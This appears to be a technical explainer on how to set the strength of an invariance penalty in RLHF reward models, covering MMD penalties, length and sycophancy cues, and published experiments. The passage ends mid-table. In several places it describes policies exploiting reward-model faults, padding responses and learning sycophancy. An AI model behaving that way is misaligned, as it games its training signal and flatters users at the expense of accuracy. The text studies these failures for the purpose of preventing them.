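# Choosing the strength of an invariance penalty for reward models without out-of-distribution preference data

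## What does the penalty weight control in a reward model?

A reward model is a program, usually a language model with a new final layer, that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it on human judgements of responses, then use its scores to train a second language model, the one people will talk to. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It can go wrong because a reward model can learn to score the wrong thing. If annotators mostly preferred the longer response, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the language model trained on its scores will write long answers even when the extra length adds nothing.

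One way to reduce a reward model's reliance on spurious cues, which are features that should not affect its score, is to add an invariance penalty to the training loss. This term grows when the score depends on such a cue, and it is multiplied by a number called the penalty weight, written λ. Choosing λ is difficult because the most useful evidence would be human preferences from conditions where the cue no longer accompanies the preferred response, and developers usually have no such data.

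### From preference pairs to a trained policy

The training data consist of preference pairs: a prompt $x$, two responses, and a label saying which one an annotator preferred. Write $y_w$ for the preferred (or "chosen") response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

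$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that scores 2 points higher is preferred with a probability of about 88%. Training fits the scoring function $r$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible, by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, $-\mathbb{E}[\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))]$. A pair ranked correctly by a wide margin adds almost nothing to this loss, while one ranked wrongly by a wide margin adds a lot.

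The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that raw reward-model outputs can have arbitrary scale as well as arbitrary offset, and suggests subtracting the mean. Of the two, only the scale will matter here.

In the next stage, the language model being trained (the policy) writes responses and the reward model scores them. An optimiser then adjusts the policy to raise its average score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the initial model. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, report that higher scores usually go with better responses early on, but with continued optimisation the policy exploits faults in the reward model and quality falls. Some of these faults are hard to see in advance because the optimiser uses the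 sizes of the scores as well as their order. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that a dependence on length can distort the scores without changing how the responses are ranked.

Length is a useful running example because it is easy to measure and is linked to the labels for a legitimate reason. Annotators are told to pick the more informative response, which tends to be longer (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*). The link persists in recent models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between score and length of 0.27 to 0.37 for three open 8-billion-parameter reward models on RewardBench 2, a standard test collection. A correlation of that size does not prove a fault, since the longer responses may have been better. We would need to know whether the score would change if only the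 length changed.

### Counterfactual invariance and its measurable stand-in

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned that question into a definition, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, carried it over to reward models. Let $Z$ be the cue and $T$ the prompt together with its response. Let $T(z)$ be the prompt and response that we would have seen had the cue taken the value $z$, with all else fixed. The reward is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

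$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

For length, this means a 100-word answer must get the same score as the 50-word answer the same writer would have given with the same merits.

A data set contains only the 100-word answer, not the second one, so we can't check the definition on observed data. The second answer is also hard to create, because cutting half the words of a response tends to cut some of its content too, as Wang and colleagues explain with nearly the same example. But under suitable assumptions about how the data arose, a counterfactually invariant reward must also be statistically independent of the cue, $r(T) \perp Z$. Long responses as a group must then have the same distribution of scores as short ones, which anyone with a list of lengths and scores can test.

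Independence is a weaker property than counterfactual invariance. The following example adapts a construction from Fawkes and Evans (2023), *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, to rewards. Suppose each response scores either high or low, and a coin toss decides whether it scores high when long and low when short, or the reverse. At every length, half the responses score high and half score low, so score and length are independent. Yet every response's score would change if its length changed. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions bounds how often a prediction would stay the same if the cue changed.

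Results in practice have been better than that worst case. Veitch and colleagues planted an artificial marker on common words in product reviews so that the marker predicted the rating, then penalised dependence on it. With the better-suited of two penalties, only 1.4% of predicted labels flipped when they swapped the marker, and ordinary accuracy fell little. Still, λ controls how strongly training enforces a proxy for invariance, and a reward model can satisfy the proxy completely without meeting the definition of invariance.

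### The penalty itself

To push the score towards independence, a developer needs a number for how far from independent it currently is. The usual choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed as a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. In words: take a family of smooth functions, average each function over the first distribution and over the second, and report the largest gap between the two averages. A kernel $k(a,b)$, which measures how similar two values are, fixes the family and gives a formula that needs no search:

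$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')],$$

where $a, a'$ are independent draws from $P$ and $b, b'$ independent draws from $Q$. This is the similarity within each group less the similarity across them. With a Gaussian kernel, $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2s^2}$, where $s$ is the kernel width, it equals zero only if the two distributions match in every respect, spread and shape included.

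Length takes too many values to compare them all, so Wang and colleagues sort responses into $M$ bins by length and compare every bin with every other. Their full objective is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big] \;+\; \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}^2(P_m, P_{m'}).$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss over the preference data $\mathcal{D}$. In the second, $P_m$ is the distribution of scores among responses whose length falls in bin $m$, and the sum runs over pairs of bins. The weight λ sets how much a reduction in the summed discrepancy counts against an increase in the preference loss. At λ = 1, a model change that raises the preference loss by 0.01 lowers the total objective if it reduces the summed discrepancy by more than 0.01. At λ = 10, the reduction only has to exceed 0.001.

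Wang and colleagues test this penalty in two forms. The unconditional form, written above, pools all responses. The conditional form separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones and applies the penalty within each group. Suppose half of all responses are long, and annotators chose 70% of the long ones and 30% of the short ones. A reward model that agreed with every label, scoring 1 for chosen and 0 for rejected, would average 0.7 on long responses and 0.3 on short ones. The unconditional penalty penalizes that difference. The conditional penalty is zero because all responses within each group get the same score, whatever their length.

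Whether the unconditional or conditional penalty is right depends on how length and label came to be associated. According to Veitch and colleagues, the unconditional penalty fits when the text causes the label and a hidden common cause links the label to a cue such as length. The conditional penalty fits when the label causes the text or, under some further assumptions, when the link comes from how examples were selected for the data set. The wrong penalty can make a classifier more sensitive to the cue, as the unconditional one did on one of their review data sets. Wang and colleagues derive the unconditional form from a causal diagram in which length directly influences the annotator's label, but neither form does better in all their experiments.

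### The two ends of the scale

At λ = 0 the penalty disappears and the reward model uses length as freely as the training labels encourage it to.

At the other extreme, a reward model gives every response the same score. All its bins match, so its penalty is zero and it is invariant to length and everything else. Its Bradley-Terry loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ per pair, the same as giving each response a 50% chance of being preferred. As λ grows, a nearly constant score eventually minimizes the total loss, unless the model can match the bins another way. Veitch and colleagues observed this kind of collapse in a classifier for sentence pairs. When the penalty was too strong, the classifier returned the same label for every input, and its accuracy on the group of examples it handled worst fell to zero.

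Before a reward model collapses, it can sharply lower the penalty by shrinking its scores, without relying any less on length relative to everything else. Dividing every score by ten, for example, leaves every ranking unchanged. If all the scores in one bin equal 0 and all those in another equal 1, the division reduces the squared MMD with a kernel of width 1 from 0.79 to 0.01. Smaller score differences raise the Bradley-Terry loss, since they imply odds closer to even, but with a large enough λ the drop in the penalty outweighs this increase. A falling penalty alone is therefore poor evidence that a reward model has stopped using the cue.

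Complete invariance may also be undesirable. Fawkes and Evans show that, for models with discrete variables, if the cue affects every part of the input, then constant functions are almost always the only invariant ones. Length plausibly affects much of a response, such as how many points it covers and how carefully it qualifies them. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the legitimate part of the input is statistically independent of the cue. Where careful writers produce longer and more accurate answers, that assumption fails, and the penalty discards information about accuracy as well as length.

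Li and colleagues similarly warn that the MMD penalty for reward models can collapse the scores of response groups that really differ. They describe the penalty as matching chosen responses to rejected ones, which the objective above does not do. Their concern still applies to the unconditional form whenever quality and length are correlated.

### Why a value of λ does not transfer

An intermediate value of λ, such as 1 or 10, means little outside the setup that produced it, because the size of the penalty it multiplies depends on at least four other choices.

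Reward scale and kernel width act together, because a Gaussian kernel depends on the gap between two scores divided by its width. For the earlier example of two bins with scores of 0 and 1, a kernel of width 1 gives a discrepancy of 0.79, and a kernel of width 10 gives 0.01, about 79 times less. For that gap, λ = 1 with the narrow kernel therefore gives about the same penalty as λ = 79 with the wide one. A simple proportional correction would not work in general, because the measured discrepancy goes to zero both when the kernel is extremely narrow and when it is extremely wide, as Gretton and colleagues note. They set the width to the median distance between data points, which they call a heuristic.

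The number of bins matters because the objective sums the comparisons between bins instead of averaging them. Ten bins make 45 pairs and thirty make 435, so going from ten to thirty length bins can increase the penalty nearly tenfold at the same λ. Wang and colleagues used between 10 and 30 bins for length, and 60 for demographic groups.

Batch size, the number of examples processed in each training step, affects how accurately the MMD is estimated, because training recomputes it on every batch. Gretton and colleagues point out that the simplest estimate is biased upwards. For two bins with identical score distributions and $n$ responses each, its expected value is $\frac{2}{n}(1-\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the average similarity between two independent scores, although the true value is zero. The excess is slight with 64 responses per bin but can reach 0.25 with 8. The model can reduce it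 only by making all scores more alike, which pushes the model towards the constant reward. Gretton and colleagues' unbiased estimate removes the excess but is still noisy in small samples.

The samples in each bin can easily be small. In Wang and colleagues' length experiment, each batch held 128 pairs, or 256 responses, spread over eight processors. If these were divided evenly among thirty bins, each bin would get eight or nine responses, or only about one if the code computed the penalty separately on each processor.

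Veitch and colleagues applied the penalty to the logarithms of their classifiers' predicted probabilities, with a kernel width of 10 and batches of 1,024. A λ of 10 in that set-up is hardly comparable to a λ of 10 in a reward-model study. Even within one study, the suitable λ can change from one data set to the next.

### The same choice under other penalties

Methods that replace the MMD also require choosing the strength of a penalty. Li and colleagues train a second network to predict the cue from the reward model's internal representation and penalise whatever makes the prediction succeed, weighting this penalty by their own λ. Miao and colleagues, who don't specify a cue, use an information bottleneck, which penalises how much the internal representation retains about the input, and must decide how tight to make it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation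 Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the representation into a part that determines the reward and a part meant to hold everything irrelevant. They then train an adversary to detect preference information in the second part so that the encoder learns to remove it. Their loss has four weights to set.

### The missing preferences

If suitable data existed, a developer could choose λ by training one reward model for each candidate value and checking which best predicts human preferences where length no longer predicts the label. Such preferences are out-of-distribution, meaning they come from different conditions than the training data, while in-distribution preferences come from the same conditions. Veitch and colleagues could run this kind of trial because they controlled how strongly sentiment was associated with the label. They trained on reviews in which the two agreed 30%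 of the time and tested on sets with other rates of agreement. In one of their two prediction tasks, the classifier without a penalty did worse than chance once agreement reached 80%.

Reward-model developers are seldom in that position. They typically have one pool of labelled pairs, gathered under one set of instructions, so any pairs they hold back for validation have the same link between length and preference. Conditions change when the policy begins to write its own responses, but by then the reward model is already in use and no annotator has compared those responses. One possible substitute is to alter the length of responses in existing pairs. Without something like this, developers have to choose λ on data in which relying on length still helps predict preferences.

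## Why does ordinary validation accuracy favour a weak penalty?

In ordinary validation, a developer trains one model for each candidate λ and keeps the one that ranks the most held-out pairs correctly. This favours a small λ because the cue still helps predict the labels of those pairs, so a reward model that doesn't use it loses accuracy on them, even if it would do better elsewhere. A simple model of a single preference pair shows how large that loss can be and what is gained in return.

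### A worked example

This example is an illustration with made-up numbers. Take the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one, and suppose that this difference is

$$d = q + w\,s.$$

Here $q$ is the gap in quality between the two responses, $s$ is the gap in the cue (such as length), and $w$ is how heavily the reward relies on the cue relative to quality. The reward model ranks the pair correctly when $d > 0$. A stronger penalty makes $w$ smaller. It may also shrink all the scores together, but that doesn't change the rankings, so only $w$ matters for accuracy.

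Suppose that $q$ and $s$ are each normally distributed with variance 1 and are independent given the label, so once we know which response won, the quality gap carries no information about the cue gap. In the training data, $q$ averages 0.674 and $s$ averages 0.842, both in favour of the preferred response. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Quality alone predicts $\Phi(0.674)$ = 75% of the labels correctly, and the cue alone predicts $\Phi(0.842)$ = 80%.

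Now let $m$ be the mean of $s$ in whatever conditions we want to know about. A sum of independent normal variables is normal, so $d$ has mean $0.674 + wm$ and variance $1 + w^2$. The probability that it is positive is

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.674 + w\,m}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right).$$

In training conditions, $m$ = 0.842. If the cue becomes neutral, $m$ = 0. If it reverses, so that the worse response tends to be longer, $m$ = −0.842.

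| Reliance on the cue | Training conditions | Cue neutral | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ = 1.25 | 86% | 66% | 41% |
| $w$ = 0.6 | 84% | 72% | 56% |
| $w$ = 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

With ordinary validation pairs, the developer sees only the first column of results and keeps $w$ = 1.25, which does best there. The fraction inside $\Phi$ peaks at $w = m/0.674$, which is 1.25 for $m$ = 0.842, so the best $w$ on any data set depends on that data set's $m$. A larger validation set gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong value.

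Choosing the penalty by validation loss instead of accuracy has the same problem. With these distributions, the true log-odds that one response beats the other are about $1.35\,(q + 1.25\,s)$, so the Bradley-Terry loss also has its minimum at $w$ = 1.25. Training with λ = 0 reaches that value given enough data, so ordinary validation would choose no penalty.

Reducing $w$ from 1.25 to 0.6 lowers accuracy by less than 2 points in training conditions, but raises it by 5 or 6 points when the cue is neutral and by 15 when it is reversed. The developer turns down this tradeoff, though it is a good one if there is any real chance that conditions will change. Full invariance lowers accuracy in training conditions more, by 11 points.

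### What happened when researchers varied λ

In 2021, Veitch and colleagues ran roughly this experiment on text classifiers. They trained many copies of BERT, an early language model, with either the conditional or the unconditional penalty and with values of λ spaced logarithmically from 0 to 128. In the test with planted markers, each classifier read the first twenty tokens of a clothing review and predicted whether its rating was high. The marker matched the rating 30% of the time, so predicting the opposite of the marker was right 70% of the time.

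When the researchers swapped the marker, 1.4% of predictions flipped with the best conditional penalty, compared with 2.8% with the best unconditional one. Strong unconditional penalties could also make classifiers insensitive to the marker, but only with what the paper calls "very low in-domain accuracy". This loss of accuracy makes sense because the rating causes the text here and the unconditional penalty applies even to a perfect classifier.

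The sweeps on less artificial data show the same pattern as the worked example. On reviews where sentiment was the cue, classifiers trained with the matching penalty did better when the association between sentiment and the label changed, but somewhat worse under training conditions because they no longer exploited it. On sentence pairs, the cue was a negation word, which often accompanies the label "contradiction". The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the group of examples where it was lowest, but slightly reduced overall accuracy. In both cases, someone choosing λ by ordinary accuracy would have rejected a useful penalty.

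A falling validation score is hard to interpret because mismatched and matching penalties can both cause it. The score drops in all three experiments, but a developer relying on it would have been right to avoid a strong unconditional penalty in the marker experiment and wrong to avoid the matching penalty in the other two. The size of the drop is not a safe guide either, since the most robust model in the worked example loses the most validation accuracy.

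These sweeps compare models trained with different penalties, so they don't separate the effect of model selection from that of training. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, come closer by changing only the validation set. One task was to predict from photographs of faces whether a person had a beard. The cue, hat-wearing, was strongly associated with the label in the training data, and this association was reversed in the test data. Ordinary training with ordinary validation reached 16.8% accuracy on the test data. The researchers rebalanced the validation set by matching each photograph with one that had a similar cue but the opposite label, and accuracy rose to 37.4% with the same training procedure. For invariant risk minimization, which adds a different kind of invariance penalty, accuracy rose from 20.4% to 47.4%. They report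 similar gains on Colored MNIST, a set of coloured digits.

All of these figures are still below the 50% expected from random guessing. A better validation set can only help select the best of the candidates that training produced. But much of the failure came from selection, and the authors attribute that to the spurious correlation in the validation data.

### Does the cue accompany quality, or do annotators reward it?

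The discussion so far assumes that annotators picked the better response and that the cue happened to come with it. If they had rewarded the cue itself, the training data would look much the same, but the remedy would be different.

If the cue merely accompanies quality, the problem is which pairs the developer collected. The same annotators would still choose the better response in pairs where length is balanced or reversed, and accuracy on those labels would favour a small $w$. The developer can collect such pairs or give more weight to existing pairs in which the shorter response won.

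If annotators like long or flattering answers for their own sake, their labels on the new pairs will also lean towards the cue, and more labels from the same people will repeat the error. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a version of this for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. They assume unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit it. They consider pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them, and average the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response. The learned reward gives agreeing responses the higher mean score if this average is positive, but not if it is negative. Sycophancy in this analysis is "a feature of the preference distribution", so no amount of data will remove it.

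Because the theorem averages log-odds, the learned reward can favour correction on average even when annotators prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose annotators compare one agreeing response with ten corrections. They prefer it to nine of them 60% of the time, but to the tenth, an excellent one, only 1% of the time. The nine contribute log-odds of 0.41 each and the tenth contributes −4.60, so the average is about −0.09, which favours correction.

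To measure annotators' bias towards validating responses, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly responses in three human preference collections validated the user. The share of pairs in which the preferred response was more validating exceeded the share in which it was less validating by 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, which crowdworkers labelled, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three.

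The breakdown by type of claim is more informative than the totals. When the user made a valid factual claim, the gap was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Agreement is usually correct in these cases, so it seems to be a cue that accompanies quality, although a model could still learn from it that agreement is rewarded in general. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The Chatbot Arena result looks like annotators rewarding agreement itself, while the Community Alignment result suggests that other people, under other instructions, would not. The comparison can't prove either interpretation, because the responses in a pair differ in more than agreement.

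Changing only the cue and asking people again separates the causes more cleanly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to add one cue at a time, then collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per cue. They compared these with 2,500 examples from the data that had trained several open reward models. In those examples, when only one response had the cue, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time for list format and 54.4% for jargon. With the cue isolated, the correlation between list format and human preference rose substantially, while the correlation for jargon fell. People seem to like lists themselves, whereas jargon's small advantage probably came from other features of the responses that used it. A hundred pairs per cue is a small sample, and an isolated cue may be more noticeable than in ordinary reading.

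Rebalancing the pairs should mostly be enough for jargon. If annotators actually reward a cue, the developer first has to decide whether they are wrong to do so. If they are, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative annotators, and auditing and reweighting the data by whether the user's claim was valid.

Another approach is to restrict what the reward model may learn from the labels. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a reward as a weighted sum of graded behaviours. Its labels came from a language model following a written constitution that discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. The proposed fix is to forbid positive weights on undesirable behaviours. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest deduction for agreement that stops policy training from increasing sycophancy, so the size of the penalty depends on a behavioural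 target rather than on fit to the labels. This correction needs a reliable detector of agreement, and they have not tested it empirically. Both methods accept some disagreement with the annotators, so validation accuracy on their labels is the wrong measure of either method.

### When a penalty raises ordinary accuracy

Ordinary validation accuracy does not always favour a weak penalty. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers to tell water birds from land birds, with the background as a spurious cue. When background and bird type were unrelated in the training data, classifiers with an MMD penalty outperformed unpenalised ones on both the training distribution and shifted distributions.

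A finite sample always contains some accidental association between cue and label, and a penalty stops the model from fitting it. In the worked example, suppose the cue is neutral in training ($m$ = 0), so that the best $w$ is zero, but a small sample happens to produce $w$ = 0.3. Accuracy is then 74% instead of 75%, and ordinary validation would correctly favour a penalty. For this to happen, the sample must be small enough for the accidental association to matter, and the penalty must be consistent with how cue and label are related. The unconditional penalty used here requires them to be unrelated, either in the data as collected or after reweighting.

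Reweighting means multiplying each example's loss by $P(y)P(v)/P(y,v)$, where $y$ is the label and $v$ the cue. If there are two equally common labels and two equally common cue values, and the label matches the cue in 90% of examples, matching examples get a weight of 0.56 and the others a weight of 5. Makar and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays, predicting pneumonia with the patient's sex as the cue and a 90% association in training. They measured the probability that the model scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it.

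| Training method | Same association as in training | Association removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Penalty without reweighting | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Reweighting without penalty | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Reweighting with penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The combined method beats ordinary training even under training conditions, but reweighting accounts for all of that gain. The penalty itself helps only when the association goes away, where it adds 0.06. A developer who compared the last two rows on ordinary validation data would judge the two methods equal or drop the penalty.

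Even with an association in the training data, a penalty can raise ordinary validation accuracy, because unpenalised training can rely on the cue too much. A cue is often easier to learn than quality. If a limited sample led to $w$ = 2.5 in the worked example, accuracy under training conditions would be 85%. A penalty that lowered $w$ to 1.25 would raise accuracy to 86%, and a stronger one would lower it again. Some reward-model studies report better in-distribution accuracy with a penalty. Such a gain is a good sign, but the penalty strength that maximises it can still be far too weak. At $w$ = 1.25, the model is right only 41% of the time when the cue reverses.

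### When the cue is worth keeping

Relying on the cue, as ordinary validation favours, is the right choice if conditions will not change much. In the worked example, $w$ = 1.25 beats full invariance whenever $m$ exceeds 0.32, so the share of labels the cue alone predicts could fall from 80% to about 63% before the invariant model became the better choice.

People may also want the cue. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected response displayed the cue. Disagreement with human judgement fell by 17.1 points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list format and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before this training, the models had favoured lists about as often as people did and sycophancy less often, so the training overcorrected. Judged by agreement with people, the models were better without the extra training on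 these two cues, though this doesn't settle whether people ought to like sycophancy.

Even a model that must withstand the worst change in the association between cue and label should sometimes use text that the cue affects. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor does not in general have the best worst-case performance, because it discards every part of the text that the cue influences, including parts that help in all conditions. An enthusiastic reviewer, for example, may write a longer and more detailed review, and the detail makes it more helpful wherever it appears. The best invariant predictor is also the best in the worst case when the association is purely spurious, meaning that the discarded parts give no further information about the label, and when every value of the cue occurs with more than one label.

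A cue can also stand in for a variable missing from the model's inputs. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study an outcome with two causes, $Y = C_1 + C_2 + \text{noise}$, where only $C_2$ is observed. A third variable, $X = C_1 - C_2 + \text{noise}$, has no effect on $Y$ but carries information about the hidden cause. All the causes and noise terms have variance 1. If the training data contain no shifts, predicting from $C_2$ alone gives a mean squared error of 2, and adding $X$ lowers it to 1.5. Their general condition implies that predicting from $C_2$ alone is more accurate once the noise in $X$ has more than three times its original variance. A change in the mean of $C_1$ can only make $X$ more valuable.

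For a reward model, the hidden cause might be the writer's care, with length as the stand-in. A policy that learns to pad its answers adds length unrelated to care, and this kind of change eventually makes the stand-in harmful. The right penalty strength therefore depends on which change the developer expects and how large it will be.

Invariance did badly in one application to real data, predicting hourly bicycle rentals from the weather. Invariant causal prediction, which keeps only predictors whose relation to the outcome is stable across days, found no such predictors. Its mean squared error on held-out days was 47.4, against 35.1 for ordinary least squares. Anchor regression has a parameter that trades accuracy for robustness, and cross-validation within the training days always set it to a value that made the method nearly identical to least squares. On held-out days from the same two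 years, anchor regression did no worse than least squares.

Zuo and Wang propose deciding when to trust the stand-in from the distribution of inputs in the new conditions, which requires no new labels. They also prove that this approach has a limit, because extra variation in $C_1$ and extra noise in $X$ can produce exactly the same distribution of visible variables, although the first makes $X$ more useful and the second makes it less useful. By the same reasoning, a wider spread of response lengths could mean that care now varies more between responses, or that some of them contain more padding. A developer could not tell which from the lengths alone, and would need either labels from the new conditions or outside knowledge of what had changed to choose between a weak penalty and a strong one.

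## How have published reward-model studies set the weight?

Researchers who add a penalty to a reward model usually try between four and eight strengths, the largest being 16 to 1,000 times the smallest. They differ more in how they use the results. Some report every value they tried, and some report one without explaining the choice. Others keep the value that did best on a public benchmark and then present their score on that same benchmark as the result. Only some of the methods below use the MMD penalty, and one corrects a finished reward model without changing the loss, but each has a number that sets the strength of the correction.

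### Reporting every weight

Wang and colleagues tested a range of weights in their length experiment and never settled on one. They combined five values of λ (0.1, 1, 3, 10 and 100) with three numbers of length bins (10, 20 and 30), then trained four policies on each of the 15 resulting reward models, for a total of 60. The four policies differed in how heavily training penalised drift from the initial model. For comparison, they trained 56 policies on a reward model with λ = 0, varying the drift penalty, the learning rate and a simple deduction for length. They scored every policy by how often its responses beat those of the initial model and plotted the scores. The policies trained with the MMD penalty had the higher smoothed average and the better Pareto frontier, which is the set of policies that no other policy beats on both axes.

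This is a reasonably fair comparison of two methods. The baseline got almost as many attempts, including seven sizes of length deduction, and there is no hidden choice of λ. The comparison is less useful to a developer who needs a single λ, because the policies on the frontier are the best of 60, and finding them requires training and judging all 60.

The grid also covers fewer distinct penalty strengths than it has settings, because the penalty grows with the number of bins. For example, λ = 1 with thirty bins penalises about as strongly as λ = 10 with ten bins.

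Wang and colleagues also ran a check that needs no human labels. They sampled 50 responses to each prompt, ranked them with reward models trained at different values of the weight λ, and computed the average length at each rank. Higher weights moved shorter responses towards the top. This confirms that λ affects how the models rank responses by length, but it can't identify the right value. Raising λ could turn a preference for long responses into a preference for short ones, and even equal average length at every rank would be the wrong target if the longer responses were better.

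They also varied the weight in an experiment on discrimination. They trained on 35,567 HH-RLHF examples that mention demographic terms, sorted into 60 groups by age, gender and race. They then asked the trained policies to make decisions about people, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant, and estimated how much each demographic attribute affected the answers. The average effect was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. They plotted these effects for different weights alongside the win rate on 1,000 ordinary prompts. The win rate changed little.

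Wang and colleagues sensibly show bias and usefulness together, but they don't list the weights in this sweep or say which one produced the averages. They set aside 5% of the data for validation but don't say whether they used it to choose the weight. When gender and race could be inferred only from a person's name, the conditional penalty cut the effect of age from 0.261 to 0.060 but raised the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264. The averages hide that increase, so a developer who used them to choose λ would have accepted it without noticing.

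### Judging by the measured bias

In their sycophancy experiment, Wang and colleagues used prompts that each contained a question and the user's hesitant but correct answer. They put the phrase "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred response with 80% probability and in front of the rejected one with 20% probability. They trained reward models with λ at 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1, 3, 5 and 10, then chose one and trained a policy on it. They don't say which λ they chose or how.

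To measure the bias, they sampled 50 responses to each test prompt and calculated the percentage of prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. Averaged over three runs of policy training, this was 92.67% with the ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one.

The improvement is hard to interpret because a prompt passes if even one of its 50 responses omits the phrase. If every response had the same chance of containing it, 19.78% would correspond to a chance of 96.8%, since $0.968^{50} \approx 0.20$, and 92.67% would correspond to 99.8%. The chance surely varies between prompts, so the real reduction may be much larger, but the published figure is compatible with a policy that still uses the phrase nearly all the time. The user's answer is correct in these prompts, so the test measures only the use of a stock phrase and can't show whether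 the policy endorses mistakes.

A measure of bias is a risky way to choose λ, even when it is more sensitive than this one, as Wang and colleagues' experiments with "concept bias" show. They took reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon and filtered them so that every positive review was linked to a particular concept, such as food or music. The task was to classify a review as positive or negative, with the correct label as the preferred response and the wrong label as the rejected one. Their bias score is zero when the concept's presence doesn't shift predictions in either direction.

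The conditional penalty had a weight of 0.1 on Yelp, 0.3 on IMDB and 0.1 on Amazon. The unconditional penalty had weights of 0.5, 3 and 1. All the other reward-model settings they list, such as the learning rate and batch size, were the same for the three data sets, so it looks as if they tuned λ separately for each, but they give no rule. These are the IMDB results, with the figures for music, acting and comedy in that order:

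| Reward model | Bias score | Accuracy without the concept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.5, −20.9, 20.1 | 77.8, 75.5, 69.9 |
| Conditional penalty, λ = 0.3 | 2.9, −7.7, 8.0 | 68.9, 54.8, 58.0 |
| Unconditional penalty, λ = 3 | 9.5, −13.2, 12.4 | 88.9, 89.5, 85.3 |

Choosing by the bias score would select the conditional penalty for all three concepts, but the resulting classifier does little better than chance on two of them. Accuracy on reviews that do mention the concept also fell, to between 56% and 61%. This resembles the collapse towards a constant reward, because a classifier whose output doesn't depend on the review has a perfect bias score. The unconditional penalty reduced the bias less but made the classifier much more accurate.

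On Yelp, by contrast, the conditional penalty cut the bias for "price" from 18.9 to 0.5 while accuracy without the concept rose from 59.3% to 97.2%. On IMDB, a large fall in bias came with a large loss of accuracy, perhaps because the weight was too strong or because the conditional form was wrong for that data. Results at other values of λ would have helped to separate these explanations, but Wang and colleagues report only one value for each penalty and data set.

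### Judging by benchmark accuracy

The clearest selection rule comes from Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. Their method rewards responses for being on topic. A small decoder tries to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from a representation of the response. The reconstruction error $s$ should be low for a response that addresses the prompt, whatever its length or tone. The training loss for a pair is

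$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) + k\,(s_w - s_l)\big),$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the errors for the preferred and rejected responses and $k$ plays the part of λ. If the preferred response is less on topic than the rejected one, the added term is positive. The pair then looks as if the model already ranks it correctly, and it has less influence on training. Lu and colleagues show that, for a flexible enough model, the learned reward equals the ordinary reward minus $k\,s$.

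They tried four values of $k$ on two sizes of Gemma 2, an open language model. They compared the results by accuracy on RewardBench, a public collection of preference pairs in four categories (chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning). The "by category" columns below count each category equally, and the "by pair" columns count each pair equally.

| $k$ | 2B, by category | 2B, by pair | 9B, by category | 9B, by pair |
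|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.50 | 72.46 | 83.09 | 83.22 |
| 4,000 | 74.97 | 71.73 | 82.70 | 83.04 |
| 16,000 | 75.97 | 73.30 | 84.22 | 85.63 |
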